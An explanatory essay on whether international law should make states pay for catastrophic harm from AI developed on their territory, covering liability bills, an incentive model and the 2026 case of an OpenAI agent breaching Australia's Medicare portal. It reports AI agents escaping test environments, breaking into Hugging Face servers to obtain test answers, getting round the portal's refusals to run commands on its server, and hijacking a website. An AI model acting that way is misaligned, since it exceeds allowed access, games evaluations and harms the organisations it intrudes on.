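# State liability for catastrophic harm from AI, and whether it would restrain rival powers

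## The proposal and the law it builds on

State liability for AI harm is a proposed rule of international law that would require a country to compensate other countries when an AI system developed within its jurisdiction causes a catastrophe. The country that hosts the developer is the home state, and a country that suffers the harm and demands redress is a claimant state. Governments have accepted this kind of liability before, for instance for damage from falling satellites. Supporters expect that liability would lead governments to supervise their developers more closely. Critics doubt that claimant states could obtain compensation from a powerful state that refuses to pay.

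In an invented case, a company trains a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. During an internal test the model gets out of its isolated network and copies itself, and within days hospitals, banks and power grids on four continents stop working. Losses come to $500 billion, of which $450 billion falls outside the company's home state. The company is worth a fraction of that and goes bankrupt. Under the proposal, the affected states would claim the unpaid part of the $450 billion from the home state's government, which had the power to inspect the laboratory and forbid the test.

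### Who would pay, and who says so

Most proposals to make someone pay for AI harm would hold only the company liable. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, published a model bill for American states. It would class the development of a frontier AI model (one of the most capable of its day) as an abnormally dangerous activity, the legal category that covers blasting with explosives. The developer would then be strictly liable for catastrophic harm, so a victim would have to prove the harm and its cause, but not that the developer was careless. The developer also could not argue in its defense that the model had acted on its own. Tsalidis (2026) explains in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* that the institute proposes this because one failure could do more damage than any victim, deployer or insurer can absorb.

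Others besides the institute look to liability law to discipline developers. *Some underrated reasons why the AI safety community should reconsider its embrace of strict liability* lists the legal scholar Gabriel Weil and the Legal Priorities Project, a research group, among them. According to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), a core dispute in the American debate is whether companies should be liable for all the harm their AI agents cause or only for harm that reasonable precautions would have prevented. Existing law mostly takes the second approach. According to Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, a developer now pays only if it skipped a well-established precaution that the plaintiff can prove would have prevented the harm.

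None of this requires the home state to pay. A hospital in Kenya would sue the company, probably in an American court, and could collect only what the company had left.

A smaller group of writers looks to governments. Llerena (2023), in *Global Governance of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence*, sketches a treaty organisation whose members would outlaw certain high-risk models by default and license exceptions, much as countries license trade in endangered species. He wants the treaty to secure safety and accountability, and he divides accountability into transparency, oversight, complaints and enforcement. Under enforcement, a court or other authority could penalise a member state for failing to control a private company under its jurisdiction. The penalties he mentions include financial sanctions and expulsion from treaty bodies or trade blocs, neither of which compensates the injured.

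Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that states already have a duty to regulate AI that might kill on a vast scale, even without a new treaty. They base this duty on human rights law, which obliges states to protect life, and on the precautionary principle, which forbids waiting for scientific certainty when the possible harm is irreversible. They acknowledge that the principle's legal standing is contested. Cecil Abungu has made the narrower claim that the United States could be violating its international obligations by failing to take serious action on AI.

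*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) is mainly about compensation. Tran examines nuclear power schemes, in which the operator pays first with public funds as a backstop, and asks how far they would carry over to AI harm that crosses borders. She deliberately recommends no particular institution. Supporters of state liability have to answer her objection that, because AI is a commercial business, a public guarantee could leave the profits with companies and the losses with taxpayers. She notes that few scholars favour schemes the state underwrites in full, unless the government is deeply involved in the risky activity or benefits directly from it. A home state could partly answer the objection by recovering from the company what it had paid abroad, known as recourse, though a bankrupt company would have little to recover.

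The full rule, under which a government would pay foreign governments for a catastrophe caused by a private laboratory, therefore combines ideas from several of these writers, none of whom has drafted the whole rule. The pressure on governments comes from Llerena and the concern for the victims from Tran.

### Responsibility and liability

International lawyers distinguish state responsibility from state liability. State responsibility means the consequences a state bears for breaching an obligation. State liability means a state's duty to compensate for harm, and in its strict form that duty exists even if the state broke no rule.

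The standard text on state responsibility is a set of articles that the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, finished in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but courts treat much of their content as customary law, which binds states without a signature. Under the articles, a claimant must show that the conduct is attributable to the state and that it breaches one of that state's international obligations. An omission counts as conduct. Whether the claimant must also prove intent or negligence depends on the obligation.

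That last point helps with AI, where intentions can be impossible to reconstruct. Nuno Marques argued in March 2026 that opaque systems lead the law to focus more on effects, causation and foreseeability. In his view, a state that deploys an AI tool for cyber operations without adequate testing should answer for the harm it could have foreseen, whatever its officers intended. But he writes about AI that states themselves use, and private companies develop most frontier models.

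Under strict state liability, a claimant state would have to prove harm and causation but not a breach. No general rule imposes such liability. A state owes it only under a treaty it has accepted, as states that launch satellites have done for damage on the ground. In its 2006 principles on losses from hazardous but lawful activities, the Commission recommended strict liability for the operator rather than the state, and asked states to make sure that victims receive prompt and adequate compensation. Without a new treaty, a claimant state would therefore have to prove a breach after an AI catastrophe.

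### Why a developer's conduct is not its government's

A state acts through its organs, such as ministries, armed forces, courts and police. Their conduct is attributable to the state even when they exceed their authority, and Marques applies this rule to AI. If an army deploys an AI system and the operators go beyond their orders, the state is still responsible for what they do. The 2001 articles extend attribution to bodies that exercise governmental powers under national law, to people who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control, and to conduct that the state later adopts as its own.

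An ordinary AI company fits none of these descriptions, even though it operates under its country's laws and may sell to its country's army. The International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, set a demanding test in its 1986 judgment in Nicaragua's case against the United States over the contra rebels. The United States had financed, trained and equipped the contras, but the court declined to treat their abuses in general as American acts because the United States had not had effective control over the operations involved. Under that test, a tax credit for a data centre would not make a company's acts those of the state either. The answer could be different for a government laboratory, or for a contractor that runs a dangerous test on a ministry's orders.

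Some lawyers have wondered whether an AI system's behaviour could count as an act of the state. A 2024 post on Verfassungsblog, a forum for legal scholars, finds little support for this in the 2001 articles, which assume human actors, and turns instead to the state's duty to prevent harm from its territory. Druzin and colleagues also arrive at a state duty, but they derive it from human rights law. That law places no binding obligations on private companies, so the duty to restrain them has to rest on the state.

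A claim over a private developer would therefore usually concern the government's failure to regulate. The claimant would accept that the company caused the harm, but would accuse the home state of breaching due diligence, the duty to take reasonable measures against harm from its territory, including harm by private actors. The government's own inaction is clearly attributable to it. Both kinds of claim can arise from the same events, as they did in the Tehran hostage crisis. When militants seized the American embassy in 1979, the International Court of Justice did not regard the initial attack as Iran's act. It still found Iran in breach for failing to protect the embassy, and it held that the occupation became an act of the state once the Iranian authorities had endorsed it.

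A state can be held responsible for failing to prevent harm and still owe no compensation, though. In 2007 the same court ruled that Serbia had breached its duty to try to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica, but it awarded Bosnia no financial compensation because Bosnia had not shown with sufficient certainty that Serbia would have averted the killings if it had done its duty. A claimant state in an AI case might likewise prove that the home state had no inspectors but be unable to prove that inspectors would have stopped the accident.

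States may also disagree about which of them is the home state. Chesterman (2021), in *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, warned that it may be impossible to link some harmful systems to a specific jurisdiction. In Tran's example, a firm in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on an American open model, and the chatbot gives bad advice. The local firm is the obvious defendant, but the American developer's position remains unsettled. In Llerena's more serious example, a laboratory releases a capable model with all its code, and an unknown person adapts it to cause immense harm. The proposal applies most clearly when a system escapes from the laboratory that built it.

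### What accountability can consist of

A state must first stop any wrongful act that is still going on, and may have to give assurances that it will not happen again. For AI, this could mean ordering a developer to shut down a model or suspending a type of training run. These steps would be worth more than compensation to a claimant state if the model were still running in its networks.

The responsible state must then make reparation in the forms set out in the 2001 articles. Restitution restores the earlier situation where possible, for example by returning stolen data, though that does not deal with any copies. Compensation covers damage that can be expressed in money, including lost profits the claimant can establish. Satisfaction addresses injury that the other two do not repair, through an acknowledgement of the breach, an expression of regret or a formal apology. Governments sometimes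 pay without admitting responsibility or apologise without paying.

If the home state refuses, an injured state may take countermeasures to press it to comply. These are non-forcible acts that would otherwise be unlawful, such as suspending promised trade concessions.

States can also act together. The UN Security Council can order sanctions that bind every UN member, and a treaty organisation can suspend a member's rights. Llerena would add a gentler process, modelled on the work of the board that oversees the drug treaties. That board consults a country that risks becoming a centre of illicit production, asks for remedies, and alerts all parties and the public if nothing changes. He emphasises real penalties because a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and colleagues found that international treaties had mostly failed to produce their intended effects, except for trade and finance treaties and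 treaties with enforcement mechanisms. Llerena cautions that trade treaties may look better partly because their effects are easier to measure.

### Why courts need a state's consent

Unlike a national court, an international court needs a state's consent to hear a case against it, because states are legally equal and no higher authority has placed a court above them. The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only if both states have agreed, either for that one case, through a treaty clause, or by a general declaration accepting the court's jurisdiction in advance. The United States withdrew its general declaration in 1985, while Nicaragua's case against it was still pending. The People's Republic of China has never made one. A state with a strong claim against either country could therefore find that no court has jurisdiction to hear it.

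A new AI treaty could contain the missing consent. Llerena recommends letting any party start binding proceedings alone, and he advises drafters to avoid two weaker models. Arbitration under the endangered species convention requires both sides to agree, and parties to the Basel Convention on hazardous waste may refuse to go to court or arbitration. He also sees some use in letting states complain to the Security Council, as the Biological Weapons Convention does. But the United States and China hold vetoes there, so the procedure would work best against the countries that matter least to frontier AI.

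Druzin and colleagues suggest avoiding this obstacle by going through human rights bodies that already have the power to hear complaints, as climate litigants have done. This route is promising in Europe, but the United States has not joined the protocol that lets individuals complain under the main UN covenant on civil and political rights, and China has signed the covenant but not ratified it.

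### What the AI treaties provide

No AI treaty makes states liable to one another for the harm their developers cause. The closest is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which Druzin and colleagues call the first legally binding international treaty on the risks of AI. The Council, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union, adopted the convention on 17 May 2024 and opened it for signature on 5 September. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union signed it that day. China had taken no part in the negotiations.

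After signature, the convention still needed ratification by five signatories, at least three of them members of the Council, and then a three-month wait before it could enter into force. *The Global Risk in Trump's AI Action Plan and the Need for Governance* (Martin and Kelly, 2025) lists the convention among the measures "currently in place", but governments had only concluded the treaty, and it was not yet in force.

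The number of ratifications makes little difference to liability. The convention obliges its parties to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to give people remedies under national law. It has no clause requiring one party to compensate another for a catastrophe. A party that broke its obligations would incur ordinary state responsibility, but the convention leaves disputes to negotiation or another peaceful method the parties choose, and does not require them to go to court. It also excludes national defence and most research on systems not yet available for use, which is where a laboratory accident would begin.

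The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, places duties on the providers of AI systems but gives foreign governments no claim against a home state. Martin and Kelly want a new and much narrower binding treaty on the conditions under which companies and states develop the most advanced models. It would include reporting and verification but no duty to pay. They think it is feasible because it would leave the rest of the AI industry alone.

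## How liability would give a government reason to restrain its developers

A government deciding how closely to supervise its AI laboratories will consider the damage an accident could do to its own people. It has much less reason to consider damage abroad, because foreigners don't vote in its elections or pay its taxes. Economists call harm that falls on someone other than the risk-taker an externality. In his 2024 essay *Your AI Breaks It?*, Gabriel Weil argues that companies are likewise more willing to take risks when other people pay for the harm. State liability would address the same problem in governments by making them pay for damage abroad.

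The general argument predates the debate about AI. Posner and Sykes (2007), in *An Economic Analysis of State and Individual Responsibility Under International Law*, compare state responsibility with vicarious liability, the rule that makes an employer pay for an employee's wrongs. They argue that both give a third party an incentive to control the wrongdoers. On their account, states usually escape responsibility for the acts of private citizens because they have less control over them. Supporters of state liability for AI must therefore show that a government can control a handful of large laboratories better than it controls its citizens in general, which seems plausible.

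### When restraint pays

Suppose that a government can lower the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe by restraining its developers, whether through an inspectorate or through a ban on some kinds of training run. The restraint costs the country an amount C each year in enforcement and lost business. A catastrophe would do total harm H, of which a share s falls abroad. The collection rate k is the share of that foreign harm the government can expect to pay for, after doubts about proof, judgment and payment. Restraint pays for the government when

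(fall in probability) × H × [(1 − s) + s × k] ≥ C

The term in square brackets is the harm that the government has reason to count. It includes all harm at home, but harm abroad only to the extent that claimant states can collect compensation for it. The government counts none of the foreign harm when k = 0 and all of it when k = 1.

In an invented example, H is $1 trillion, 80% of it falls abroad, and restraint would cut the yearly probability from 2% to 1% at a cost of $6 billion a year. Restraint would reduce expected harm by 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion a year, only $2 billion of it at home. Without liability, the government would have to spend $6 billion to save $2 billion, so it would leave its developers alone, and the world would be $4 billion a year worse off than with restraint. With full collection, restraint would save the government the whole $10 billion. The government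 would break even at k = 0.5, where restraint would save it $2 billion at home and $4 billion, half of the $8 billion, abroad.

The threshold moves with the cost of restraint and with the share of harm abroad. Here are the collection rates at which restraint begins to pay, with the same H and the same fall in probability:

| Yearly cost of restraint | 50% of harm abroad | 80% abroad | 95% abroad |
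|---|---|---|---|
| $4 billion | pays without liability | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| $6 billion | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| $8 billion | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| $12 billion | never pays | never pays | never pays |

When 80% of the harm falls abroad, each extra $1 billion in the cost of restraint raises the required collection rate by 12.5 percentage points. Above $10 billion, no collection rate is high enough, and none should be, because restraint would then cost more than the total harm it prevents. The government of a large economy already takes more of the harm into account than the government of a small one, because more of it falls at home. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if damage were spread evenly over the world economy, its share of harm abroad, s, would be near 0.75. For a laboratory in Singapore, s would be close to 1.

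A collection rate of 0.5 is harder to reach than it looks, because the rate is the product of several uncertain figures. A home state might estimate that claimants have a 70% chance of proving their case and then a 50% chance of finding a tribunal that can rule for them, and it might expect to pay 60% of any award. The collection rate, k, would then be about 0.21, and restraint in the example would save the government only $3.7 billion, much less than restraint would cost. The rate would reach 0.5 if all three figures were about 80%.

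The formula also leaves out benefits abroad. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), prefers negligence to strict liability for AI developers partly because it takes better account of the good that a risky activity does for outsiders. A government would likewise restrain its laboratories too much if it paid for all the harm they did abroad but earned nothing from the foreign patients their discoveries cured. For companies, Weil answers that developers and their customers will accept higher prices if the benefits exceed the risks. This works for a service the developer sells but less well for a model it gives away.

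### What company liability covers

A government could rely on company liability, which would make developers more careful even without a foreign claim against the state. In the United States that liability is still weak, because a victim must usually prove carelessness. Ryan Calo, a law professor, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose a stricter rule under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful.

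In *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?*, Weil illustrates the difficulty with an incident from July 2026. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, with some safeguards reduced, when the models escaped their isolated environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get the answers to the test. If an employee had done this, OpenAI would have been liable however carefully it had hired and trained that person. Because an AI system has no legal duties, Hugging Face would have to prove that OpenAI or its staff had been careless. Weil doubts that it could, since OpenAI's precautions were not obviously unreasonable and nobody has settled what counts as reasonable care when testing such a model.

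The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, the model bill of July 2026, would remove the need to prove fault. It covers the development and training of a frontier model as well as its release, so an accident during an internal test would count. A developer falls under it after a training run of more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The harm must reach one of four thresholds:

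- the deaths of 100 people
- serious injury or illness in 500
- property damage above $1 billion within twelve months
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure

If several developers contributed to a model, a victim could recover the full amount from any of them. The bill would also void contracts that shift liability to customers.

Foreign victims might be able to use the bill, because it applies if the harm reaches the enacting state or its residents, or if the developer sold the model there. Under that wording, a Kenyan hospital could sue in California over a model sold there, though a judge might hesitate to apply one American state's law to injuries on another continent. If the hospital sued in Kenya instead, it could have trouble enforcing the judgment against a developer with no assets there. Weil suggests treaties under which countries would enforce each other's liability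 judgments.

The bill does not require developers to carry insurance, so claimants could collect no more than the company's assets and any insurance it had chosen to buy. Weil calls this the judgment-proofness problem. Once a disaster is big enough to bankrupt the developer, one ten times bigger would cost it nothing more, so liability does not deter the additional harm. The thresholds also exclude smaller harms. The Hugging Face intrusion, which reached some internal datasets and credentials, would probably fall short of all four.

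Weil's *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, published in Just Security in October 2026, calls for three changes to make companies answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks. Bills in Rhode Island and New York would make developers liable, however careful they had been, for conduct by their systems that would be a legal wrong if a human did it, provided no user or intermediary is to blame. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators of both parties want civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models. All of these measures stop at what the company can pay, and state liability would cover the harm beyond that.

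### How the pressure would reach developers

A home state that expected to pay for harm abroad would have to change what its laboratories do. It could require a licence for the largest training runs, much as states that are liable for damage from falling satellites license private launches. It could send inspectors to check that a test environment is isolated before a dangerous test begins. In *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, Marcus (2026) complains that some people on the American right now offer company liability as a reason not to regulate. State liability would be harder to use in that way, because regulation is a government's main means of lowering its own bill.

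Compulsory insurance would put a price on the risk before anything went wrong. Weil wants the requirement to start when a company begins using a model internally, or even earlier, since the Hugging Face attack began before release. According to the Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, insurers often base AI policies on simulated tests of how likely a model is to make errors, which amounts to an audit. But a company that would owe nothing for harm has nothing to insure, and Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, warn that insurance without liability will probably not make companies bear the cost of their risks.

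The market for AI insurance is tiny compared with the risk. Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, offers cover for model errors of up to $50 million, and the foreign harm in the example is 16,000 times that. The head of one AI insurer told the Hindustan Times that the biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if anyone sold it. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, proposes four policies to build an American market, but he wants insurance to speed the spread of AI, whereas a home state worried about foreign claims would want insurers to refuse some customers.

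Recourse, the government's right to recover from a developer what it had paid for the harm, would give developers a more direct reason to be careful. A company worth $200 billion could repay at most a quarter of an $800 billion bill, but its shareholders could lose their whole investment, so they would have reason to ask about safety before an accident. The government would need a domestic law that gave it this right, and it would have to be willing to use it. It might well prefer to spare a company that its army and stock market depended on.

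### Why a government might not respond

Weil himself doubts that liability deters governments the way it deters companies. Sovereign immunity generally shields governments from other states' courts, and officials respond more to political than to financial incentives. He is referring to governments that run dangerous AI systems themselves, but the same doubt applies to governments that only supervise them.

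The cost of restraint falls in a leader's first budget, but the leader will probably have left office before any liability comes due. In the example, a leader who does nothing has a 92% chance of finishing a four-year term before any catastrophe happens. If one does happen, the claims may take another decade. A leader who gives half weight to bills that arrive after the term would find restraint worthwhile only with full collection (k = 1), and one who gives them less weight would never find it worthwhile.

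The leader would not pay the claim personally either. A foreign claim of $800 billion comes to about $2,400 for each person in the United States, and a government that borrowed the money could spread repayment over decades. Voters may punish a government for the catastrophe itself, but they would do that even if no other country made a claim.

Making states pay in advance would bring the cost forward. Tran lists collective compensation funds among the features of existing schemes that might suit AI harm. In the example, the expected foreign harm is $16 billion a year without restraint and $8 billion with it. If each home state paid its expected foreign harm into a common fund every year, restraint would save the government $8 billion in the current budget, on top of the $2 billion of harm avoided at home. The government could raise the contribution through a levy on its developers, with higher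 rates for those with weaker controls. Provided that states agreed to join and kept paying, the cost would arrive while the government was still in office, and the levy would pass it on to developers.

Some catastrophes would cost more than any state could pay. The American federal government collects roughly $5 trillion a year, so a foreign bill of $80 trillion would take all its revenue for sixteen years. Human extinction would leave no one to sue. But being unable to collect matters less for deterrence at this scale, because the catastrophe would also ruin the home state. With the other figures in the example unchanged, once H reaches $3 trillion, the harm at home is enough to justify restraint without any liability. Below $600 billion, restraint is not worth its cost even if the full liability is collected. Liability changes the government's decision only when H is between those two figures.

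A government that accepted a 2% yearly risk of extinction would therefore need no foreign creditor to make it act, unless it expected a rival to build the same system anyway. More probably, a government would not believe the figure. If officials think restraint would cut the yearly probability from 0.2% to 0.1%, they will not spend $6 billion on it, because it would reduce their expected liability by only $1 billion a year even if the full debt could be collected. Weil considers it a strength of liability that nobody has to agree on the size of the risk beforehand, because people who expect little harm also expect to pay little. This is a strength only if the sceptics are right, since otherwise the bill comes too late to change their minds. Contributions to a common fund would help here too if someone other than the government set them, because a sceptical finance minister would then have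 to pay according to outsiders' estimate of the risk.

### Penalties for near misses

For harms too large to insure, Weil proposes that courts award punitive damages for earlier, smaller accidents. When an AI system does limited damage but could easily have done far more, the developer would pay compensation for the actual harm plus punitive damages scaled to the disaster it risked. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) also recommends expanding punitive damages for catastrophic risks that insurers cannot cover.

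The method depends on how often near misses happen. Weil calculates that if there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, penalties can account for harm up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss. If there are only ten, penalties can account for only ten times that loss, which leaves out the most extreme risks. In that case, he would consider a licensing system like the one for new drugs.

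Penalizing a home state for near misses would answer several of the objections about governments. If near misses were 100 times as frequent as catastrophes, the state in the example would have two a year. A penalty of $8 billion for each would cost its government $16 billion a year, the same as its expected foreign harm. A rich state can pay $8 billion, and the leaders who had allowed the test would face the demand. Two near misses in a year might also persuade officials who had dismissed the risk.

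The obstacles are considerable. Reparation between states compensates for injury and does not punish, so a treaty would have to create the penalty. A court would also have to estimate how bad an accident might have been. Weil concedes that this requires better ways to measure what a model can do, and he wants technical researchers to prioritize them. In the Hugging Face case, all the evidence suggests that the models escaped only to get the test answers. A court might reasonably put the catastrophic risk close to zero, or it might decide that a model with a different goal could have used the same escape to attack a power grid.

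### The incentive to hide incidents

Penalties for near misses would also create an incentive to hide them. Ramakrishnan expects the threat of liability to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, which is dangerous when society relies on developers to discover those risks. He considers liability on its own inadequate and in some respects perverse.

Outsiders may not notice an incident unless the developer tells them. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. Mondaq's *Frontier AI Meets Frontier Cyberlaw* reports that two of the three learned of it only when Anthropic called them months later. Sometimes the developer does not know either. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, notes that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was behind the Hugging Face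 breach, by which time Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. A developer that feared an enormous penalty would have less reason to search its logs or tell the victims.

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) draws on nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity to argue that thorough documentation reduces the liability of responsible developers. The argument is strongest where liability depends on fault, because good records can prove that the developer took care. Under strict liability, taking care is no defence, and the records may help to prove that the developer's model caused the harm.

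Governments would also be tempted to hide evidence. Under a due diligence rule, if a ministry had ignored an inspector's warning, that warning would be excellent evidence for a claimant state. Strict liability would make such a warning less damaging, but the government would still gain by hiding the origin of an attack, which it could try to do by classifying the logs on national security grounds.

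A treaty could give governments more reason to disclose what they know. Tran describes European reforms that shift part of the burden of proof to AI companies through presumptions they must rebut. States could agree on a similar presumption, so a government that withheld the logs would have to prove that its developer's model had not caused the harm. They could also reduce the compensation owed by a state that gave prompt warning, since the warning might save more lives than the money would. Ramakrishnan proposes letting government bodies or neutral outside experts check that developers are investigating their risks properly. But once the home state has to pay for foreign harm, its inspectors work for a defendant, so claimant states would have reason to insist on the outside experts.

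## The OpenAI breach of Australia's Medicare portal, 2026

In June 2026 OpenAI lost control of an AI agent during a test, and the agent broke into an Australian government website. It did little damage, and Australia pursued the company rather than the United States. Apart from its scale, the incident resembles the accident that supporters of state liability worry about, in which a private laboratory's system gets into a foreign government's computers.

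### The breach and its discovery

OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicine as part of an internal evaluation. The agent ran on an unreleased model that lacked the safeguards usual in public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. It then turned to a portal where researchers look up aggregate figures on Medicare, the country's universal health insurance. This was on 18 June in the United States and early on 19 June in Australia.

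The portal refused some of the agent's requests, and the agent found a way around this. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, compared this to scaling a fence. OpenAI later explained that the model, without an account or password, had made the server run instructions sent through the public page. The agent read parts of program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server.

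OpenAI did not discover the breach until 11 August, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026). It had been searching the records of billions of evaluation and training runs for similar behaviour since the Hugging Face intrusion in July. The company then waited another 30 days, which it spent "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. On 10 September, 84 days after the breach, it emailed a public mailbox that receives tips about security flaws at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare.

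The Australian government was slow too. Services Australia's security staff first looked at the email almost 36 hours after it arrived, and they confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard of the breach nine days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed it to reporters in New York on 23 September, while attending the United Nations General Assembly.

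On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. He called the breach accidental and "not super sophisticated", as The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* reports.

The harm was small. OpenAI found no evidence that the model reached patient records or passwords, deleted data or kept its access, and Marles called the impact relatively minor. He also described the agent's visits to three other Australian sites, including the Institute's, as entirely normal. That description is hard to reconcile with the later timeline, in which the agent tried to get the Institute's non-public data.

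Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) describes the breach as possibly the first known hack of a government website by an AI agent. OpenAI agents had already taken over a German website in the spring and used it as a bulletin board for other agents, but this became public only in September. Anthropic reported a fourth incident of its own that month, and Google and Meta also disclosed cases. By October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

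### Whom Australia pursued

Albanese complained to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and promised legal consequences. His government set up a taskforce to consider whether anyone had committed an offence and whether Australian law was fit for such cases. It also commissioned a rapid review, which the prime minister's department ran with the country's cyber security agencies, its AI Safety Institute and Services Australia.

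On 10 November the government published the review's 18 recommendations and accepted them all, but withheld the findings. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes a recommendation that the government "consider" mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a set time. Another recommendation suggests a "failure to prevent" offence. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* explains that a company would commit this offence if a model it had developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. The government also announced a regulator that could penalise AI companies, for example for failing to report cyber incidents rapidly. The government plans to bring the legislation to parliament in 2027.

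These measures all apply to future incidents. In November, the Australian Federal Police said they had received no formal report of a crime in relation to the June breach and had not opened an investigation. Later that month, at a senator's request, the government presented almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach to parliament.

Australia's public demands all went to OpenAI, and none of the announced measures is aimed at the United States government. Information Age's account of the measures mentions no claim against Washington or American response to the breach, though Australia may have protested privately.

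Australia had reasons not to involve the American government. It was already in dispute with Washington over its social media ban for children, and it wanted AI companies to train models in Australia, partly to gain influence over them. Hall (2026), in *OpenAI’s agent hacking Australia is a warning for governments everywhere*, quotes the political scientist Michael Horowitz, who expected Australia and OpenAI to resolve the matter because Australia wants the company there. Rajesh Veeraraghavan, a scholar at Georgetown University, told Hall that responsibility should rest solely on the companies that make the agents.

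OpenAI changed its conduct after the breach. Kwon told the inquiry that it would now notify victims immediately, even before it fully understood an incident. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, it also began monitoring models in real time during tests, with an alarm for improper internet contact. OpenAI made these changes without any claim against its government, and the reports of the hearing mention no payment to Australia. Publicity and the prospect of regulation in a country where it wanted to do business were apparently enough to prompt them. A laboratory with no business in Australia would have had less reason to respond.

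### Whether the agent's conduct was an American act

If Australia had brought a claim against the United States, the most direct one would have been that the United States itself broke into the portal. Australia would then have had to show that the agent's conduct was attributable to the American government. Cory Alpert, a former White House official, writes in the Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent* that nothing suggests the government ordered the intrusion, and that OpenAI does not appear to have ordered it either. Under the effective control test from the Nicaragua case, defence contracts with OpenAI would not make the conduct attributable to the United States without such an order.

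Attribution would be more plausible if an American agency had commissioned the evaluation and directed how OpenAI ran it. Even then, the United States would have a defence in the International Law Commission's commentary on its 2001 articles, under which a state answers for people it directs only if their conduct was an integral part of the operation, not incidental to it. American lawyers could argue that the operation was research and that the break-in was not part of it. Australia would reply that an agency that tests an AI agent on the open internet without the usual safeguards has to expect some break-ins.

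The United States could also have become responsible for the breach by adopting it afterwards as its own act, as Iran did with the occupation of the American embassy. Defending OpenAI against Australian criticism would not have been enough, and the United States had no reason to go further.

### Whether accidental access breaches sovereignty

Even if the agent's conduct were attributable to the United States, Australia would have to name an obligation that the conduct breached. The obvious candidate is the duty to respect other states' sovereignty. Tsvetelina van Benthem, an international lawyer, examines this duty in *Two nodes of interaction* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). She imagines a state whose defensive AI interferes with another state's sovereignty without the knowledge of the people who deployed it, and asks whether a breach requires intent. She mentions the Medicare breach but treats it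 as a matter between a company and a government, not yet a dispute between states.

Following the Tallinn Manual 2.0, an expert guide to the law on cyber operations, she gives two grounds for finding a breach. A state can infringe another's territorial integrity, or it can interfere with or usurp inherently governmental functions. She assumes that such a rule binds states in cyberspace and sets aside the debate about whether it exists.

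The United Kingdom's attorney general said in 2018 that he could not derive from the principle of sovereignty any specific ban on cyber activity beyond the existing ban on intervention, and a successor repeated this position in 2022. Intervention requires coercion, and an agent that looks up health statistics does not coerce anyone. The US Defense Department's chief lawyer took a similar position in 2020. He found too little state practice to conclude that customary law generally prohibits cyber operations in another state's territory that fall short of intervention or force. The United States would probably rely on this view if Australia brought a claim.

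Countries that accept the rule disagree about how much it covers. The African Union's common position of 2024 treats any unauthorised access by a state to computer infrastructure in another state's territory as unlawful, so the intrusion into the Medicare portal would qualify if it were attributable to a state. Germany excludes negligible effects. The Tallinn experts agreed that physical damage could breach territorial integrity, and most of them would extend this to a loss of function. They could not agree on anything milder, which would include reading settings and leaving a test file. The agent did not interfere with a governmental function, since Medicare kept paying for treatment. Australia would have a much better case on this ground if the agent had deleted payment records and delayed patients' refunds.

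The lack of intent is probably a smaller obstacle, since states also object to accidental intrusions. When a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023, China said the wind had blown a civilian airship off course, but the US government still called the flight a violation of its sovereignty. Australia could cite that reaction, although the rule against entering another country's airspace is much better established than any rule about its servers.

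The United States might instead plead force majeure, which excuses a state when an irresistible force or unforeseen event beyond its control makes compliance materially impossible. The plea fails if the state's own conduct caused the situation or if the state had accepted the risk. If a government agency had run this test itself, the plea would have been hard to sustain, because the agency could have kept the agent off the live internet.

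### What Washington knew and could have required

The agent was not acting for the United States, so Australia's better claim would be that the American government breached its duty of due diligence by failing to supervise OpenAI. Australia would then have to show what the American government knew or should have known, and what it could reasonably have done.

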